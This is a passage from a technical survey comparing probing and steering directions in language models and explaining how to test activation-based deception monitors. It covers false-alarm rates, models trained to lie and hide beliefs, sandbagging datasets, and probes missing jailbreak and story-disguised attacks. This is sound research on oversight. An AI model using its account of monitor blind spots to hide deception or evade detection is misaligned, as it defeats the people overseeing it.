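Ablation leads to the same conclusion. Projecting out the discriminant leaves 96% of the class gap in the first coordinate, and a new probe trained on what remains would score about 0.75, close to the 0.76 from the first coordinate alone. Projecting out the mean difference makes the class averages identical in both coordinates. A team that tested only the discriminant, the better detector, would wrongly report that the concept has no causal role here.

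Whether the mean difference has more causal effect than the discriminant depends on the model's later layers, so researchers have to test it by intervening. If the later layers in the example used only the second coordinate, the discriminant would be the best steering vector as well as the best detector. It would move that coordinate 1.4 times as far as the mean difference would, and ablating it would remove nearly the whole gap.

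### Comparing a whole family of directions

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so equal length is a crude basis for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead compared directions at strengths that caused equal side effects. They applied each direction while the model processed 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then compared steering effects at the strength where each direction produced the same small divergence.

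They also tested the directions in between, with the family

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ gives something close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Adding λI is necessary anyway, because a covariance estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the worked example τ is 0.52, and setting λ = τ turns the discriminant (1, 25) into the milder (1, 2.7).

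The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the true answer's likelihood relative to that of the best false answer. For sentiment, the probe used Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the shift from negative towards positive words.

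Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. With the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they compared the range of directions that the data could not distinguish from the best one for steering with the equivalent range for probing. In 59 of the 60, the steering range lay further towards the mean difference than the probing range. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had no steering effect. In 55 of the 59, the two ranges did not overlap.

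The position of the best steering vector within this family is far less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, and even the best probe steered about as strongly as the mean difference. But the probe took whole reviews as input, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the probe took the steering prompts as input instead, the intermediate direction's advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction gained a clear advantage in two models when the experimenters rotated the activations instead of adding a vector, and at some layers even with plain addition. A team can count on the best probe and the best steering vector being different, but it has to search for the best steering vector again in each new setting.

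A first-order account of why the split appears so regularly assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference, Δμ, affects the behaviour. The steering effect is then proportional to the strength of the largest push within the side-effect budget, times the cosine between the direction and Δμ. At the probe end of the family, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and pushes within the budget could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as with Δμ, too little to make up for the low cosines. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher in every case, but they were too low for sentiment and for Gemma, so pushes at right angles to Δμ sometimes steer as well.

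A probe sometimes steers as well as the mean difference, or nearly as well. For a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer at all, the goal of steering was to make the model admit ignorance instead of guessing. Among wrong answers that the model had given inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the share of admissions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, and steering with the best probe raised it by 32. The figures were 30 and 28 in Qwen, and both were 18 in Gemma. All these results concern three concepts and models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Also, a shift in answer likelihoods may not change which answer the model gives.

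A further experiment shows that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activation spaces on neutral text, then used them to carry directions from one model to another. A steering vector is a displacement, so the forward map carries it. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so carrying it means mapping the new model's activations back into the original model's space and scoring them there. Carried this way, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Probes carried into Gemma as if they were steering vectors kept at most 17%. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, but part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text.

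### Why the angle does not predict steerability

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a researcher can compute the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction instead of running the steering experiment. It tests this on two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B, a small chat model.

The first behaviour was that the model, when asked for JSON (a data format), always wrapped it in markdown code markers. The model's output weights contain one vector for every token. The researchers built a direction by subtracting the vector for the opening code marker from the vector for an opening brace. Scores along this direction separated wrapped from clean output. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

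The second behaviour was inventing facts about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, a probe and the mean difference each separated questions about real and invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more. Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output vectors of words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine was −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12 with a second detector, which they built from openers such as "Unfortunately". Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

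Covariance cannot explain this failure, since the mean difference itself fails to steer. More likely, one direction represents that an entity is invented while the other produces refusals, and the model may connect the two only weakly. Deleting the detector's component left the model's next word essentially unchanged, so the detector can track invented entities without much effect on the output.

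The headline suggests that a low cosine predicts poor control, but the same paper rejects that reading for three reasons:

- For format, the cosine of 1 came from using the same vector in both roles. A detector computed from activations was almost perpendicular to the format direction, even though format is easy to steer.
- There is no single detecting direction. The two detectors for invented entities both separated the classes almost perfectly, yet their cosine with each other was only 0.11.
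- The difference between the two behaviours showed up in a functional test, which asked whether the steering direction also works as a detector. The format direction did, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7.

Another reason is that models with similar cosines can behave very differently. All four models in the study had cosines between 0.12 and 0.20, but Gemma invented answers to most questions about fake entities, while Llama 3.2-1B refused to answer any of them.

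A more basic objection, shown by the worked example, is that angles depend on units. The discriminant (1, 25) and the mean difference (1, 1) are about 43° apart. Multiplying the second coordinate by 5 and dividing the later weights applied to it by 5 leaves the model's computation unchanged, but the mean difference becomes (1, 5). The discriminant also becomes (1, 5), because the new covariance is the identity, so the angle drops to zero. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that the ordinary angle between a probe and an intervention direction need not measure how related they are.

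Even the stability of the 0.12 may come from the short word lists used to build the two directions. The cosine was almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200), which Galeone and colleagues treat as a signature that pretraining leaves in the model. But the word lists overlap. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts for one and against the other. If the token vectors had equal lengths and were otherwise unrelated, that overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11 in any model.

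The steering results are also better than the title suggests. Adding the detector built from word lists cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Compared with no intervention, adding a version rotated 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals on held-out questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. But the held-out test didn't include the original direction. In the pilot on 20 invented entities, the original direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question, so the benefit of the rotation remains unproven.

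A probe's confidence on an example does not predict steerability either. In a medical question-answering task, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it. Erasing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model also used it for the task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction for answering correctly, including a probe's weights and the mean difference. None consistently raised the success rate on held-out questions, although those tests were small. A model that never learned a fact may have no direction that supplies it.

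### Directions that steer but barely read

By the same formulas, a direction can also read a concept poorly but still steer it. If the variance of the first coordinate in the worked example rises from 1 to 100, the AUROC of the mean difference falls to 0.56, close to chance. Adding the mean difference still moves the used coordinate by 0.71 per unit, because the extra noise doesn't change the size of the shift.

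In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on Gemma-3-12B, the mean-difference directions for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, yet both steered the model. A team that rejected directions with poor AUROC before trying to steer with them would have missed two that worked.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found a related mismatch in function vectors. A function vector is the mean difference in activations between prompts with worked examples of a task and prompts without them. Adding it can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To see whether a model already held the answer, he applied the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation through the model's output weights and lists the most likely tokens. A task's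 answers counted as decodable if they appeared in the top ten for more than 10% of the questions at some layer.

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the answer could be decoded but steering could not elicit it. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit that description. In 10, steering elicited the answer but the lens could not decode it. Both methods succeeded in 58, and neither did in one. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, but the lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of the questions at any layer. Feeding the function vectors themselves through the output weights mostly gave word fragments, not answers. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an instruction, which the later layers carry out.

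Part of the mismatch comes from the limits of the lens. A small neural network trained on the same activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, but no decoder recovered it in the other 5. Nadaf also ran a second network on shuffled labels as a control. The control was needed for the colours of objects, where the real probe looked excellent in every model but the control did too, because a few common colours cover most answers.

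"Decodable" also has a narrower meaning here than in the correlational test. The lens test checked whether the answer token could be decoded from ordinary activations. It did not measure whether scores along the function vector distinguish prompts with examples from prompts without them, and they might do so very well. Gemma's mean difference is therefore the clearer example of a direction that fails the reading test but passes the steering test.

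A direction can also pass a steering test but only partly succeed in an ablation test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a single direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, across several model families. Removing the direction sometimes strongly affected the output language but did not completely erase the model's representation of language. The paper treats the direction as one useful part of a broader representation, which is consistent with the OR gate.

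### A direction that passes both interventions

Despite these failures, probe directions can be useful for intervention. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA in 11 models and reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. They then used the probe's weights as a steering vector in Qwen2-7B. Subtracting the vector raised the error rate on 617 held-out questions from 56% to 61%, and adding it lowered the rate to 52%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models responded in the same way, and across all six, the difference in error rate between subtracting and adding the vector ranged from 2.8 to 10 percentage points.

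This is compatible with the results for truthfulness in the family of directions, where the best probes steered less than the mean difference but still had some effect. Cho and colleagues did not steer with the mean difference, so a stronger vector may exist for the same models. They also observe that the two classes differ in their averages but not in their shapes. That alone does not make the mean difference the best detector, because the classes in the worked example also differ only in their averages, and the discriminant still tells them apart far better.

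Cho and colleagues tested erasure by removing the correctness direction from the activations of five models and training a probe on the rest. The probe's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, which shows that the linear information is gone at that layer. They call the direction necessary for detection. They did not measure whether the models made more mistakes without the direction, so the result does not establish that the behaviour depends on that information.

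They wanted to know how many directions the model uses to represent correctness, and their most useful caution is that neither steering nor erasure can answer this. Successful steering along one direction doesn't rule out others that would work as well. For a concept with two classes, erasing one direction is always enough to defeat a linear probe, however many directions the model uses. In the worked example, projecting out (1, 1) removed the class gap from both coordinates at once, and projecting out one direction would do the same with a thousand coordinates.

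To bound the number of causal dimensions, Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a subspace of a given dimension where swapping the part of the activation inside it between a correct and an incorrect example flips the predicted correctness. They tried 1 to 32 dimensions in five models. The best results came with one to five dimensions, and four of the models did slightly worse at 32 (in Mistral-7B, for example, the score fell from 0.927 to 0.906). Their claim of at most five causal dimensions is based on this search alone and applies only to the five models and the one layer they tested in each.

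## Testing a direction for monitoring

A deception monitor must score deceptive conversations higher than honest ones on the inputs it receives in deployment. It must also flag few enough honest conversations that the operator can check them.

As with the thermometer, a correlate can be enough. Suppose a direction responds to conflicts between an operator's instructions and a user's interests. If such conflicts accompany nearly every lie and are rare otherwise, a monitor can detect lies from the direction's score, even if some other part of the model produces them. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe a "weak hope" that lie detectors can help an audit even if they respond only to something that accompanies lying. Their "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, which takes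 much better evidence.

The price of relying on a correlate is that the correlation may fail on new inputs, so most of the work goes into looking for inputs where it does. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the behaviour and label examples of it.
2. Separate intended lies from honest mistakes and from role-play.
3. Hold out whole types of situation, not random examples.
4. Fix the threshold before looking at the test data.
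5. Compare the probe with a monitor that reads only the text.
6. Repeat the test after every update to the model.

### What a false positive rate means in practice

Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, so false alarms are the main constraint. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations, a monitor that catches 90% of deceptive ones would catch 90 out of 100. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise, and how long a reviewer would need at five minutes per alarm.

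| False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 16 hours |

In general, if π is the share of deceptive conversations, r the share of them that the monitor catches (its recall) and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

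When the base rate π is small, a monitor's precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of rπ to f, where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases this ratio by only about 11%, whereas cutting f by a factor of 100 increases it a hundredfold.

A direction can have a high AUROC and still miss many lies at a low false positive rate. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to catching 56% of lies at a 1% false positive rate and 11% at 0.01%. Catching 90% requires an AUROC of 0.995 at the 1% rate and 0.9998 at the 0.01% rate.

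Low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 honest conversations with no false alarms. Ordinary traffic can supply them, but someone has to read the conversations the monitor flags, because a few may be deceptive. If 1% of the conversations labeled honest were deceptive, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of 1%.

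### Finding lies to test on

The other half of the test set, the deceptive examples, is harder to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

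A model may say something false because it is mistaken, or out of something like reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the second case to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably similar. Researchers can change what the listener appears to believe and see whether the behaviour changes, which helps to tell reflex from strategy, but each behaviour needs its own experiment.

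It is less clear whether a false statement made in role-play is dishonest. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded the denial with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often answered AI researcher.

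A prompt may also change what the model believes. After experimenters told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

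To avoid counting mistakes as lies, researchers usually keep only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked each question five times with an ordinary assistant prompt and discarded those where the answers disagreed with the facts. This kind of filter can't settle whether a false statement made in role-play is a lie, because that depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist, because the user receives the same false content either way. An operator looking for models that scheme against it would want the opposite rule, so that flagging a villain's speech the user asked for counts as a false alarm. Either rule can work if the operator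 picks it in advance and reports role-play separately.

Researchers can also get lies from model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave in a known way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained some to believe that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, and to deny knowing it. To check whether the models held this belief, they asked for things like a French translation of a first-person sentence in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained from one Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of such cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%.

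The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed its hidden belief. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it favours monitors that read the reasoning and excludes any lie the model tells without writing down that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

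Even plain answer keys can be wrong. One widely used test asks hazardous multiple-choice questions and counts a model as lying if it answers correctly in benign settings but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer keys for the Llama 3.3 70B samples, and it disagreed with the key in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results, but nobody can verify a false positive rate of 0.01% with labels of that quality.

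### Holding out whole types of situation

Most deception probes derive from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Following Zou and colleagues, it places each factual statement after an instruction to be honest and again after one to be dishonest, then trains a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction was given. The last five tokens are left out, so the training text might be "The blue whale is the", which stops before the sentence becomes true or false. In the original study, this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on situations absent from its training data, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging).

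Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten deception datasets, where the average AUROC was 0.689. For sandbagging it was 0.518, and on one part of MASK it was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score higher than lies. But a probe trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20% scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a team that tested only on randomly held-out examples would have reported a nearly perfect detector.

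Other groups found the same gap. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a range of probes on four datasets containing different kinds of lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on one dataset at a time and tested each on five others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five probes on familiar data and on two held-out sets.

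| Study | AUROC on the type of data used for training | AUROC on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets | 0.689 on average |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.936, 0.950, 0.869 | 0.706, 0.874, 0.606 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | 0.93 on average | 0.47 on average |
| Al Zami and colleagues | 0.983 on average | 0.732 on average |
| *Probing and Steering* | 1.000 for three of five probes | 0.722 for the best probe |

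The gap between Moustafa and colleagues' two results is partly due to a difference in method. They got 0.93 using activations at a follow-up question ("Was your last response deceptive?") and 0.47 using activations averaged over the response itself.

An average score can also hide the types of situation in which a probe fails. In *Probing and Steering*, the best probe scored 0.992 on one held-out set, but no probe scored above 0.706 on the other. In the first set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. A probe could therefore succeed there by detecting the instruction, but in the second set the deception was in the answer.

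Testing a probe on a held-out topic can be misleading. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, with an AUROC of 1.000 every time. But every lie followed the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short direct questions, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template, as Nyoma concedes.

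The way to remove this confound is to put honest and dishonest answers after the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues did so with 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most earlier probes for Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt. One probe that used the instruction-pair recipe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and another, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. (A related confound, in the format of test questions, affects probes for whether a model knows it is being evaluated.)

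Von Klinski and colleagues tested what the probes had been tracking by making the true answer break an instruction. For example, the model is asked to calculate 7 + 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on other tests. Post-training teaches models both to be honest and to follow instructions, which may be why compliance and honesty look so similar in the activations.

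The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. It reached 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 with the shared ones, and scored at least 0.900 on each of three models. This small change in the training data produced a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the last confound is gone. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the confounder tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 with shared prompts, so something else was causing its errors.

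#### Which choices matter

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affect performance most, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The facts, the layer and the tokens together explained less than 11% on either model. These percentages depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor, but they suggest that a team with limited time should spend it on choosing the pair of instructions rather than searching through layers.

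They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they used the test results to choose. When they generated a new dataset for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8. They advise operators to decide which kind of deception they want to detect, then build a probe for it. That seems right, but an operator who wants to detect several kinds needs several probes, and their false alarms add up.

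Yoo and Skapars broke the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and searched the top 100 for a subset on which a probe would transfer to a new situation. Using labels from the new situation, they found that 8 to 15 components were enough to raise AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one of the insider-trading datasets and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The activations therefore already contained the useful information, but the original probe had relied more on other components. An operator would not have labels from the new situation, so they next asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would generalise. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 and 0.662, which is most of the gain in the first case and a quarter of it in the second. They did not ablate the components, so their results don't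 show whether directions that the model actually uses transfer better.

#### When a lie and the truth are the same sentence

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset.

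A direction can also score well on this dataset for the wrong reason. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every reply that denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, and one random direction in forty scored above 0.92 at the model's middle layer. An AUROC of 0.9 on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents deception.

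Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from the difference between deceptive and honest role-played personas, including personas who deny what they know. It transferred much better than probes trained on one dataset on Llama (0.916 against 0.732), and better on two of the other three models. But a version that used only the new personas flagged 88% of the lies in the hardest dataset and 95% of the honest denials.

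The next comparison used only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The persona direction scored 0.721, no better than the best random directions. A second direction scored 0.793. It was the mean difference between questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction also worked on Mistral (0.840) but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. Any team with a lie detector can run the same test by finding a sentence that is sometimes a lie and sometimes true, then checking whether the detector's score separates the two cases.

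### Setting the threshold

An operator needs a threshold for raising alarms, which AUROC does not provide. Testers should set it on ordinary traffic that they don't use elsewhere in the test, and the final report should include the recall and false positive rate at that threshold.

A small error in setting the threshold can make a large difference to measured recall. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and could match the published figure only by copying what looked like an error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all responses. With a threshold based on whole responses, recall on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. In the example of a million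 conversations, the probe would catch 73 deceptive ones, with the same 10,000 false alarms.

A threshold may also not carry over to a new situation even when the ranking does. At Llama's middle layer, a probe trained with the instruction-pair recipe had an AUROC of 0.936 on the false denials of knowledge. But when Al Zami and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught none of the 139 lies. Presumably all the scores in that dataset, for both lies and honest answers, were below the threshold.

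Setting a new threshold for each situation helps less than one might hope. Al Zami and colleagues also tried thresholds that flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Recall alone is even less informative. Moustafa and colleagues tested a logistic-regression probe at two layers. At the deeper layer, it caught 76% of the lies in one dataset, but its AUROC there was 0.31, so it probably flagged an even larger share of the honest answers.

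### Comparing with a monitor that reads text

A probe is worth including in a monitoring system if it catches lies that a cheaper or simpler method misses, or if it catches the same lies and costs less to run. The natural comparison is another language model that reads the transcript.

Cooney and colleagues ran this comparison on 31 open models prompted to lie about trivia. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw the whole conversation, including any written reasoning, except the system prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. On Kimi K2.6, which reasons in writing, the judge scored 0.98 and the Apollo probe 0.84. On Llama 3.3 70B, which does not, the judge scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84. The judge's near-chance score on Llama is to be expected, because a wrong answer to a trivia question reads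 the same whether the model lied or didn't know.

On the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, median balanced accuracy was 0.52 for the Apollo probe, 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe and 0.82 for the judge. The lies were selected using the models' written reasoning, however, which favoured the judge. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so it carried some signal that its threshold missed. For now, a text monitor is the better choice for a model that reasons openly, and a probe is most useful for a model that answers without visible reasoning. Probes would become more useful if models learned to keep their plans out of what they write.

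The comparison should also include crude text rules, such as flagging every denial of knowledge, since a probe may have learned nothing more than such a rule. A plain probe should be included too. Al Zami and colleagues tested their more elaborate detector in the setting of a public lie-detection competition. On the eight datasets they could read, it would have finished 16th of 30, while a standard instruction-pair probe at the same layer would have finished fifth.

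### Testing again after an update

A new version of a model has different weights, so a direction fitted to the old version may no longer represent the same concept. The probe can be refitted to the new version, but it then needs a new test too. Cooney and colleagues fitted a separate Apollo probe to each model. Balanced accuracy was 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B, while it rose from 0.72 on MiniMax M2 to 0.83 on its successor, M2.7.

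Further training can also make a particular lie harder to detect. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt told Qwen 3.5 27B to conceal that it knew the user's gender. The same kind of probe did worse on models that had learned this concealment through fine-tuning, even though the researchers had trained a separate one for each model. Tests with prompted lies therefore overestimate how well a probe detects lies that a model learns in training. The threshold also needs checking after each update, because the update can shift the scores of ordinary conversations.

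### A probe in production at Google

Google runs activation probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes target misuse by people, not deception by the model. This avoids the hardest part of the labelling problem, because a security expert can usually judge a request by reading it, without a theory of what the model believes.

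They tested the probes on several shifts:

- prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, although most of the probes had trained only on short ones
- conversations that turn malicious over several messages
- published jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories
- harmless security questions that resemble attacks
- ordinary traffic from a different Google product

They set each threshold on validation data that differed from the test data. Compared with a missed attack, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily. The tenfold weight applies the base-rate argument, since ordinary traffic is far more common than attacks.

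Long prompts degraded the probes' performance the most. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in them, because the other tokens dilute the attack's score. If 100 tokens of attack score 10 each and 900,000 other tokens score 0, the average is about 0.001. One probe that used the single highest token score instead flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt offers more chances for one harmless token to score high. The researchers selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long-prompt attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

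On short ordinary requests, the probe's false positive rate was 0.7%, or about 7,000 alarms per million requests. That would be too many for human reviewers to handle, but the probe can settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every request. When the probe sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the uncertainty was wide. In the deception example, a second stage would have to dismiss 99% of the 10,000 false alarms to bring them down to 100, and those alarms would come from the conversations that most resemble deception. Flash's false positive rate was 0.3% on ordinary requests but 14% on security questions that resemble attacks.

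Deliberate evasion remains an unsolved problem. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the attacks disguised with published jailbreaks. Of the attacks rewritten as stories, it missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

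## When a monitor also needs causal evidence

Held-out tests cover only the situations that a tester thought of. The main objection to relying on correlation is that it gives an operator no reason to trust the monitor in other situations. A score tracks a behaviour only while something links the two, and a tester who doesn't know what the link is can't predict when the score will stop tracking the behaviour.

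Suppose a monitor flags lies using a direction that responds to conflicts between an operator's instructions and a user's interests. The direction is active in 90% of lies and 1% of honest conversations, so a million conversations produce about 10,000 false alarms. The operator then launches a sales assistant, and such conflicts occur in 20% of its honest conversations. False alarms rise to about 200,000 per million, although neither the model nor the direction has changed.

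Real probes have failed in this way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that early truth probes failed even on negated statements. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, the AUROC of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers filtered out the text that revealed the behaviour.

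The two logic gates show what causal evidence could add to a monitor that raises an alarm whenever A is on. In the OR gate, A is sufficient for C, so the monitor never raises a false alarm, but it misses every case in which B alone produces C. In the AND gate, A is necessary for C, so the monitor misses nothing, but it raises a false alarm whenever A is on and B is off. Sufficiency therefore protects against false alarms and necessity against misses, whatever mix of inputs arrives, as long as the gate stays the same. Sufficiency is arguably more valuable for a rare behaviour such as deception, where false alarms are the main constraint. But a steering experiment is only weak evidence of sufficiency if it pushed activations much further along the direction than they go in ordinary use.

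### Do causal features transfer better?

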